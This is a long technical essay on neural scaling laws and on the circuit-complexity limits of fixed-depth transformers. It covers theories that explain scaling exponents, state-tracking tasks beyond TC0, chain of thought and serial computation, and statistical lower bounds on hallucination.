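The proof works by hiding bumps in the function. Divide the space of inputs into cells of side h and put a small bump in each, pointing up or down at random. Smoothness limits the height of a bump to about h^s. A cell contains about n × h^d examples, and averaging over them reduces the noise to about 1/√(n × h^d). If the bump is smaller than that, no method can tell whether it points up or down. The two sizes are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the squared error from guessing the bumps wrongly is then h^(2s), which is Stone's rate. A bigger network does not help, because the examples do not contain the missing information. (Without noise the exponent would be 2s/d, which for s = 2 is the 4/d of the manifold theory.)

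The table shows how much the rate depends on what the learner can assume.

| Assumption about the function | Exponent | Examples needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, 2 derivatives | 0.29 | 11 times as many |
| 40 inputs, 2 derivatives | 0.091 | 2,048 times as many |
| 40 inputs, 20 derivatives | 0.50 | 4 times as many |
| Sum of 40 functions of one input each, 2 derivatives | 0.80 | 2.4 times as many |

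The last row comes from Stone's 1985 result that a sum of one-input functions is no harder to learn, as measured by the exponent, than a single one. This result does not contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns the worst function in a very large class. Most functions in that class are a jumble of unrelated bumps, which real-world data rarely resemble.

Networks can learn such structure without being given it in advance. Sharma and Kaplan built teachers by adding the outputs of smaller teachers, for example one with three inputs and one with six. The students' activations had about nine dimensions, as expected, but the exponent matched that of a six-dimensional problem. Stone's theorem is therefore a true limit for data known only to be smooth. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for text, which has grammar, repeated facts and arguments that follow from their premises.

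### When one resource runs ahead

The geometric theory applies to data as well as parameters. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent again depends on the dimension d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) calls this the resolution-limited regime, which holds when the other resource is plentiful. The paper also describes a variance-limited regime, in which one resource stays small while the other grows very large, and predicts an exponent of 1 there regardless of the data.

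The prediction comes from an averaging argument. As a small network gets more training data, its weights approach those it would have with unlimited data, and the remaining difference comes from which examples happened to be drawn. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the excess loss shrinks at that rate. A similar argument applies to very wide networks trained on little data, with width replacing D. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 in both cases, using networks of about a thousand parameters for the first and training sets of about a hundred examples for the second.

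An exponent of 1 means fast improvement, but only toward a plateau set by the scarce resource. Ten times more data removes nine tenths of the remaining gap, which leaves little more to gain. Exponents are small in the regime where progress continues.

The exponent may not always be 1. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on standard image datasets and found exponents of about 0.5 for both width and data. They suggest that different learning rates and starting weights may explain the difference.

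### Rare skills

Text draws on an enormous number of separate facts and skills, some far more often than others, and smoothness leaves out this structure. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the kth most common skill is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). A network with the first n skills still fails wherever it needs one of the others, and the shares of all the missing skills add up to a total proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

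Data also limit the number of skills a network can learn, because it needs enough examples of each one. If every skill requires the same number of examples, D training examples are enough to learn the n most common skills, where D × n^−(α+1) equals that number. Because each new skill is rarer than the last, gains in this theory come slowly, with n growing as D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss falling as D^(−α/(α+1)).

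Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 artificial puzzles that appeared with power-law frequencies. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks became able to solve each puzzle quite suddenly, at a different network size for each, while the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. In Pythia, a family of open language models, some tokens became predictable at one particular model size, but most became predictable gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting the gradual ones depends on several skills at once, which is possible but makes the theory harder to refute.

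The theory predicts data scaling poorly. It requires a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues found 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, and the refitted Chinchilla law has 0.37 and 0.35. The published Chinchilla exponents are in the order the theory requires, but they come from the fit that stopped too early. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, and suggests that modern optimizers may be the reason. Plain gradient descent takes longer to learn a rare skill because the skill contributes little to the slope of the loss, but adaptive optimizers rescale the steps and partly offset this. In the paper's alternative model, the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal.

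The same kind of sum appears in simpler, linear models, where the data consist of independent patterns ranked by strength. Once a model has captured the strongest patterns, its loss is the sum of the strengths of the rest. Bahri and colleagues showed that if the strength of the ith pattern falls as i^−(1+a), the loss falls with exponent a in both data and parameters. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) suggests one way a power law could end before the loss reaches the entropy of the text. In its model, the strengths follow a power law only over a finite range, so performance levels off. It is not known whether the strengths of patterns in text stop following a power law in this way.

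### Crowded representations

Another theory attributes the slow gains to a bottleneck inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the model. When m is a few thousand and there are more than fifty thousand tokens, the directions that represent different tokens overlap, so a signal for one token interferes with others. Researchers call this superposition. In m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m on average. Arranging the directions carefully hardly reduces the overlap when there are many more directions than dimensions. With 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0150, while random pairs typically overlap by 0.0156.

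Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this interference makes the loss fall as 1/m. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features, and varied how many extra features the networks packed into the available space. When the networks represented only the most common features, the exponent depended on the feature frequencies, much as in the theory of skills. When they represented all the features with some overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies.

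In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the measured exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models give a similar figure. Their parameter count grows as about the 2.5th power of width, so a width exponent of 1 corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.40, not far from the fitted 0.35. However, Liu and colleagues did not study scaling with data, and they have no formula for errors that arise as the layers process the text. They note that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, where those errors should matter more.

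An exponent near 0.35 is compatible with theories based on crowded representations, a suitable distribution of skills, or a manifold of eleven or twelve dimensions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the skills and manifold theories as two regimes of a single model of how data points cluster. Equal exponents also do not imply the same mechanism. In experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues, more width and more data lowered the loss at similar rates, but more width increased the number of directions in which the network was effectively learning, while more data reduced it.

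### Predicting the exponent from the text

A harder test is to measure some property of a text and predict the exponent from it, with nothing left to adjust. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for data. Their theory uses two measurements. One is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the known context grows. In the weaker form of Hilberg's law, the excess over the entropy rate falls as n^−γ, where n is the number of known tokens and γ is 1 minus Hilberg's exponent. The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they describe as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to Hilberg's.)

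A training set of D tokens shows these links only through random noise of size about D^(−1/2). A link at distance n stands out when n^−β is larger than that, so the model can make use of context only up to a distance of D^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance. The remaining loss then comes from the text that lies beyond it, and its size is that distance to the power −γ:

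reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. At these values, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess uncertainty by only 20%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, and the predicted exponent was 0.141, give or take 0.025. Transformers trained from scratch on samples of different sizes had exponents that agreed with the predictions within the margins of error for nearly the whole usable range of both datasets. The separate learning curves for different context lengths also fell on one curve when rescaled as the theory predicts.

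This is the most precise success of any theory so far, but the evidence for it is limited. The usable context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 or more. The value of γ also comes from the losses of trained models, so the prediction is not fully independent of what it predicts. However, several kinds of model gave the same γ, including one that only looks up matching passages in the training text. The rescaling also treats the entropy rate as negligible, which may not be true at longer contexts.

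Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that their formula may point to a fundamental limit that depends only on the text. As in Stone's argument, a signal disappears in the noise. But no method can detect Stone's bumps, while the formula covers only links between pairs of tokens. A method that detects patterns involving many tokens at once might use context at distances where every pair looks unrelated. Cagnetta and colleagues mention such a case. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learn artificial data with a hierarchical structure from fewer examples than the theory allows.

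### Changing the exponent

An improvement in method can lower the constant in front of a power law or raise the exponent. A lower constant cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by the same factor, such as 3, at every scale. A higher exponent cuts it by a factor that grows with scale. If two methods start at the same loss with the same computation, and their computation exponents are 0.15 and 0.20, the first needs 10,000 times the starting computation to match what the second reaches with 1,000 times. It needs 100 million times to match what the second reaches with a million.

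Choosing the training data can have this second kind of effect. A randomly chosen new example mostly repeats what a well-trained model has already learned, which is one reason for small exponents. In 2022 Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues ranked training examples by difficulty and discarded the least useful ones. In a simple mathematical model of a classifier, the error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, which is faster than any power law. Image classifiers on three standard datasets also improved faster than a power law over the range tested. Selection reduces the number of examples needed for training, but someone still has to collect the larger pool and rank it well, and the share worth keeping shrinks as the pool grows.

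How fast the loss falls during training can also depend on whether the network learns its own features. Researchers call a very wide network "lazy" when it learns almost none. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyzed a simple network that can either stay lazy or learn features. On hard tasks, where the lazy network's loss falls with training time t as t^−r and r is below 1, learning features raises the exponent from r to 2r/(1+r). If r is 0.1, the new exponent is 0.18, and halving the loss takes about 45 times as many steps instead of 1,024 times as many. On easier tasks, with r above 1, only the constant improves. The exponent for model size stays the same in both cases.

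Ordinary networks followed the predicted exponents when they learned artificial functions and handwritten digits. On five million small photographs, they eventually improved faster than predicted. Well-configured networks already learn features, so this explains existing performance more than it suggests new gains. However, Nikolaou and colleagues found that with one standard choice of starting weights, image classifiers began to lose feature learning at less than a tenth of the width of typical large language models.

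The optimizer may also contribute to slow gains. Momentum methods move the weights along a running average of recent slopes, which smooths out noise. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that momentum with the usual fixed settings changes only the constant in the scaling law, as a larger learning rate would. The paper's own version of momentum lengthens the average as training goes on and reduces its weight at a rate matched to the data, which changes the exponent. For one moderate setting of the data's complexity, the number of steps needed to reach the lowest loss possible for a model with d parameters falls from about d² to about d^(4/3). Leaving constant factors aside, a model with a million parameters would need 10^8 steps instead of 10^12.

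A better optimizer of this kind does not change the lowest loss, so it reduces the compute needed for training without making a given model more capable in the end. Ferbach and colleagues also found better exponents than plain gradient descent when they trained two-layer LSTMs on web text. But large language models usually train with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and nobody has yet shown that the new method improves on their exponents. In simulations of the simplified model, Adam seemed to scale like plain gradient descent, whereas *Physics of Skill Learning* suggests that adaptive optimizers improve the exponent.

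Exponents can therefore be changed, but not easily. For language, the best evidence of a change is still the move from LSTMs to transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues measured it only on small models. All these changes also involved a different design, data selection or training method. Scaling alone keeps these fixed, so the exponent stays the same.

### Poor returns and large gains

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws, which had persuaded many people to invest in larger models, show extremely poor returns. He defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under the law of Kaplan and colleagues, computation then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists generally regard a problem as tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Better algorithms have been cutting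 the required computation by a factor of about 3 a year, but Ord argues that this only lowers the constant and leaves the power at 20. The scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi later based a broader case against scaling on the small exponents in these laws.

The arithmetic is right, and diminishing returns in loss are severe by every measure considered here, but the figure of 20 depends on the measure. It comes from a law that fits the whole loss and has no floor. By the published Chinchilla formula, computation grows as about the 6.5th power of accuracy if accuracy is 1 divided by the reducible loss. If accuracy is 1 divided by the whole loss, the returns eventually become worse than any power law, because the formula has a floor of 1.69 and no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94.

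The usual reply is that small reductions in loss have come with large gains in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was clearly more capable than the one before. Ord does not dispute these gains, but disagrees about what to count as the return. He thinks the investment could still make sense, because there was a lot of room to increase spending and the possible rewards were enormous.

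The theory of skills offers one way to measure progress, which is to count the skills a network has learned. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the number of skills lowers the reducible loss by only 22%. Doubling them takes twice the parameters and between 2 and 2.5 times the training text, depending on which version of the theory is right about data, so the computation grows four- or fivefold. Computation therefore rises as roughly the square of the number of skills, much more slowly than the 20th power, although both describe the same kind of loss curve. The average loss understates the gain in skills because it weights each skill by how often it comes up. Michaud and colleagues found that even in the Pythia models, most tokens had a loss close to zero, and a minority of badly predicted tokens made up most of the average.

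Counting skills has its own weakness, because it treats all skills as equally valuable. At the same exponent, the thousandth most common skill comes up about 22 times less often than the hundredth, and the ten-thousandth about 22 times less often than the thousandth. Some rare skills, such as finding the error in a long proof, may be worth more to users than thousands of common ones, so even a correct count of skills would not show whether the next hundredfold increase in computation is worth buying.

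## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

In the theory of skills, a large enough network learns every skill that appears often enough in its training data. But a given design may be unable to learn some skills at any width, because they require a long chain of steps that each depend on the previous step's result. A transformer performs a fixed number of such steps per token, which depends on its number of layers.

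### Layers as sequential steps

Each layer of a transformer updates the list of numbers for every token at once. An operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. Because all positions go through a layer together, transformers train efficiently on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

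The same arrangement limits the length of any calculation inside the network. Only layer 6 and the layers above it can use a result from layer 5. In a model with 80 layers, a chain of dependent results can therefore be at most 80 layers long, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million. Moving to the next token does not extend the chain, because the top layer's result returns to the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as text. Extra width does not extend it either, because the added calculations in each layer run in parallel. Gopher, for example, has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but the same 80 layers.

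### Threshold circuits

Computer scientists use circuits to study shallow, parallel computation. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which turns some bits into one bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

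TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k of them, or at most k, are 1. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) characterizes TC0 by the ability to count bits. Adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers are all in TC0. The class NC1 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, but the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of small gates can count n bits in depth proportional to log n, and most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

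Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. The number of bits per value can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to number the positions (11 bits cover GPT-3's 2,048-token input limit), but not to store a long input in one value. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program relied on assumptions such as infinite precision.

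The proof converts each part of the network into a threshold circuit of constant depth. This is possible because attention and the small networks between attention steps consist of arithmetic on short numbers, which such circuits can do even when a sum has n terms. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth. Widening the network makes the circuit larger but no deeper.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves, conversely, that constant-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if they get enough blank tokens to work on before they answer, with the number growing as a power of the input length. Blank tokens add parallel work without lengthening the sequence of steps, so they do not let these transformers solve problems outside TC0.

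### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3". These two swaps turn ABCDE into BCADE. In the opposite order they give CABDE, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement. With only two cups, counting would be enough, since the cups end up where they started whenever the number of swaps is even.

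A person would keep the current arrangement in mind and update it once per swap, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. A parallel method combines pairs of neighboring swaps into single rearrangements, then combines pairs of neighboring rearrangements, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but the number of layers is fixed. A wide network could use fewer rounds by combining more items at once, but the lookup table for this would be very large. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a table that combines ten rearrangements at once needs 120^10 entries, or about 6 × 10^20.

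A cleverer method might exist, but it would have surprising consequences, because David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof encodes a logical AND in a list of rearrangements. The list applies a rearrangement P if the first condition holds and a rearrangement Q if the second holds, then undoes P if the first holds and undoes Q if the second holds. Everything cancels if either condition fails, but if both hold, the objects end up in a different order, provided that the order of P and Q matters.

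With five objects, P and Q can each move all the objects in a single cycle, and so can the leftover. The leftover can therefore serve as P or Q in another AND, to any depth of nesting. Each level makes the list about four times longer, so for a circuit of logarithmic depth, the length of the final list is polynomial in the input length. A network that could track five objects through lists of any length could therefore evaluate any such circuit. The construction fails with four objects because everything cancels by the third level of nesting, and TC0 circuits can in fact track four objects.

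If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, however wide it is. On a web page that lists swaps and then gives the final arrangement, a transformer with too few layers would keep incurring extra loss when predicting the arrangement, and a fitted scaling law would count that loss in E.

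### Which limits rest on conjectures

The table lists some tasks that a fixed-depth transformer cannot do exactly at every input length if the stated condition holds. In the conditions, L is the set of problems that a program can solve with very little memory (proportional to the logarithm of the input length). P is the set that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by some power of the input length. NP is the set whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

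| Task | Condition | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Track five objects through a list of swaps | TC0 ≠ NC1 | No |
| Decide whether a network of roads connects two towns | TC0 ≠ L | No |
| Derive everything that follows from a list of if-then rules | TC0 ≠ P | No |
| Decide whether a logical formula can be true | TC0 ≠ NP | No |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | None | Yes |

NC1 lies inside L, and L lies inside P, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish the first three limits. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the limits lower in the table could still hold.

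Two results together show that transformers cannot compute the permanent, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that the permanent is outside TC0 if a very fast program must be able to describe the circuits, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that the circuits for transformers meet this requirement. However, computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, and nobody knows a fast method for it on ordinary computers either, so this limit does not reveal a weakness particular to transformers.

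As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists dozens of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science up to October 7, but no such separation appears among its titles. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described proving strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem, and noted that none are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) also leaves open whether TC0 circuits can work out what a student knows when each concept depends on others.

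The closest result in name is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic established in November with a machine-checked proof. It shows that computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains why this does not carry over to circuits that work on bits. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker, and the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Fortnow thought that settling P versus NP remained "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expected a proof that P ≠ NP before long, because he had seen AI systems prove other lower bounds that had seemed almost as hard. Even that proof would not settle whether the five-cup problem is beyond TC0, since both TC0 and NC1 lie inside P.

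Widespread belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence than it used to be. The exponential-time hypothesis, introduced in 1999, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the number of variables, and researchers derived many other hardness results from it. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. This has no direct bearing on TC0, but it is a reason to state the condition when saying that transformers cannot track state.

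### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoided the open problems about circuits by using a restriction specific to most language models. In these decoder-only models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The task is to look up a chain of answers in L tables, f1 to fL, given in the prompt:

i1 = f1(w1), i2 = f2(w2, i1), …, iL = fL(wL, iL−1)

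Here the question supplies the numbers w1 to wL. The largest table is needed last but comes first in the prompt, and the question comes at the end. The model therefore has to process each table before it reaches the information that determines which entry matters.

The proof treats the sections of the prompt as people passing messages, one round per layer. Each message is too short to convey a whole table, so after each round, many different tables would still have produced the same messages. If that is still true after the last round, the model must give the same answer for all of these tables, although their correct answers differ.

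A model with L layers cannot do the task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention operations in a layer), d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. For any fixed L, the required size therefore grows at least as some power of n. With one more layer, a model needs only a size that grows as a power of log n. A single additional layer can thus replace an enormous amount of width.

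The bound is unconditional but far too weak to exclude any existing model. GPT-3 has 96 heads of size 128, so at 16 bits per value, H × d × p is about 197,000. Even if the model had only one layer, the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than 10^84 tokens. With two layers, the prompt would have to exceed 10^1,300 tokens. Chen and colleagues also show why the result is hard to extend to transformers that let every token draw on every other token. These transformers can solve the L-table task with about log L layers, and proving a similar lower bound for them would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

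### What trained models do

Experiments on small models support the theory's emphasis on depth. In 2022 Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues trained transformers to simulate simple machines, including ones that permute five objects, over sequences of 100 inputs. Many of the networks became almost perfectly accurate with far fewer than 100 layers, so they had found parallel shortcuts instead of imitating the machine step by step. The shortcuts were less accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

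In 2024, William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal measured how many layers a model needs to exceed 90% accuracy on a version of the five-object task that uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements. The number rose with sequence length for transformers and for two state-space models, S4 and Mamba, which carry a memory from token to token but update it in a way that allows parallel training. A conventional recurrent network, which updates its memory nonlinearly at every token, needed only one layer at every length tested. On an easier task in which order does not matter, the transformers did not need the same growth in depth.

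In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas studied the internal computations of language models trained to track permutations. Some models had learned a scheme much like the pairwise combination described above. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the arrangements, then used the pairwise scheme to choose among the rest.

Not every failure in practice comes from having too few layers. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but almost never did so with two five-digit numbers. Chen and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that transformers struggle with sequential composition, and regard their theorem as a justification. But multiplication is in TC0, so the circuit bound does not explain the failure. A network may be able to represent a method and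 still not learn it from examples.

### Written steps and extra layers

Chain of thought removes the fixed limit on sequential steps because each token the model writes goes back through all the layers as input. To track the cups, a model could write the new arrangement after each swap, so each step would need only the previous arrangement and the next swap.

Written steps let a transformer solve far more than the cup problem. It can simulate an ordinary computer by logging every change to the computer's memory and using attention to find the most recent entry for any cell it needs to read. Several groups, including Merrill and Sabharwal in later work, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in P if the chain's length grows as a power of the input length. They cannot solve anything outside P this way, because writing that many tokens takes only polynomial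 time. If TC0 differs from P, the chain therefore lets them solve problems they otherwise could not. For the L-table task, Chen and colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that one layer with L written steps succeeds where L layers without them fail.

In a 2024 experiment, Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues found that chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations and other serial tasks, especially for transformers with few layers.

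Writing out tokens is slow because each one requires a full pass through the network, and the passes must happen one after another. For a model with 70 billion parameters, tracking the cups through 100,000 swaps in this way takes about 1.4 × 10^16 operations, while a short conventional program needs well under a million. Errors can also accumulate over long chains.

Theorists have proved that some tasks require a long chain of thought. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions when their tables are larger than the layer. With chain of thought it can compose functions repeatedly, but the number of tokens it writes must grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem size. In 2025 Alireza Amiri and colleagues studied an idealized kind of attention in which each position copies from one other position instead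 of averaging over many. They proved that, with this attention, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones takes a chain about as long as the string. The task is in TC0, meaning a shallow circuit can do it with no chain, so the bound comes from the restricted attention.

Adding layers is a more efficient way around this limit for some tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that if the number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, transformers can track the state of any machine with a fixed number of states and can decide whether two points in a graph are connected. For state tracking, their construction needs about four more layers each time the length doubles. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for input lengths of about 107, 80 layers for about 440,000 and 126 layers for over a billion. In their experiments, the necessary depth also grew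 roughly as the logarithm of the length, while the necessary width grew exponentially.

Under the TC0 limit, widening a network probably won't enable it to track state over long inputs. With more layers, each model still fails at some length, but a modest increase in depth lets it handle vastly longer inputs. The formula gives a depth at which suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and very deep networks have difficulty preserving signals from layer to layer. Logarithmic depth is also unlikely to be enough for the hardest problems in P, such as deriving everything that follows from a list of if-then rules.

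A recurrent design provides one sequential step per token without writing anything, but it has to process training text one token at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and suggest that any design as easy to parallelize as the transformer has similar limits, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. They also say the limits might help networks learn by leaving fewer functions to choose from. For language, the benefit of parallel training has so far outweighed the loss of sequential steps, since LSTMs, which are recurrent, needed far more computation than transformers to reach the same loss.

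### Systems without shortcuts

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to much deeper networks. According to the hypothesis, many important problems are inherently serial, so progress on them requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. Formally, these problems lie outside TC, a class like TC0 except that the depth may grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and its first three powers are about 20, 400 and 8,000. Depth in TC can grow at any of these rates, but not in proportion to the input length itself.

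If we know a dynamical system's one-step rule, we can predict its state after T steps by applying the rule T times. The pairing method could in principle shorten any such calculation by combining the rule with itself to get a two-step rule, then a four-step rule, and so on. This is easy for five cups because every combined rule is one of only 120 rearrangements. But a row of 100 cells, each containing 0 or 1, has 2^100 possible states, so a table of its combined rule would not fit in any computer. The method then helps only if the combined rule can be written more compactly.

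Some systems almost certainly cannot be predicted by a fast parallel computation. In Rule 110, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Matthew Cook proved that patterns in Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting a cell after T steps is as hard as any problem in P. If a circuit in TC could always make this prediction, every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution. Most theorists consider that very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* lists this among its limitations. The argument also does not show that the prediction requires T sequential steps. A circuit can use lookup tables for small blocks of cells to advance several steps at once, which reduces the depth somewhat.

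A system's Lyapunov exponents and attractors do not determine whether it is inherently serial. The doubling rule described earlier is chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent, but anyone who knows the starting number's binary digits can find the state after a thousand steps by deleting the first thousand digits. A system that settles to a stable fixed point also has a shortcut, because its distant future is close to that point from almost any start. The limit on networks with a fixed number of layers comes from the theory of computation, and dynamical systems theory supplies the examples.

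Running a network many times does not always provide useful sequential steps either. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, turn random noise into an output over many rounds. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* includes a theorem that a diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network remains within TC0 however many rounds it runs, because a single pass through a network that has learned to remove noise perfectly is enough to determine the answer. The theorem applies only to well-trained models whose output has a fixed size.

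All these results concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so shortcuts may exist for typical cases or approximate answers. A physics-based weather model, for example, advances the atmosphere by minutes at a time, so simulating one day takes hundreds of sequential steps. Pangu-Weather forecasts 24 hours ahead in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and its inexact forecast is good enough for many users. It is an empirical question how many practical problems have approximate shortcuts like this, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proposes testing real tasks with different proportions of serial and parallel computation to study it.

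## What examples cannot teach

A network that can compute a function may still fail to learn it because the training data lack the necessary information or the training method cannot extract it. Adding parameters does not fix either problem, but better training data or access to a reference source often does.

### Facts without a pattern

A person who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, but can't work out a stranger's birthday. Language models often answer questions about birthdays anyway, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate close to or above the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

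*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and answers. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are each the only mention of a particular person's birthday. If any one of those 20 million were removed, the data would contain nothing about that person's birthday. Since this is true of 20% of the statements, about 20% of new statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. (This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.) For these people the model can only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

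The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that are the only one of their kind, m is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of statements and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, s is 0.20, m is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this case would be at most about 20%, so nobody can raise the bound much further.

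A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here, δ is the difference between the total probability, under the model and in real text, of the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m each. If the two totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would lower the loss, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Hallucination of this kind therefore results from predicting text well, and it occurs even if every statement in the training data is true.

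More data lowers the bound, but slowly. The bound depends on the fraction of statements that appear exactly once, which shrinks as the dataset grows. With the frequencies from the theory of skills and an exponent of 0.35, ten times as much data would reduce this fraction from 20% to about 11%. Kalai and Vempala note that when frequencies follow a power law, the fraction of distinct entities that appear exactly once often stays constant however large the dataset is, but the bound does not depend on that fraction.

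The bound also depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of posts about what people ate for lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else. The title of a research article usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. When one does, the cause must be something else, such as too few parameters.

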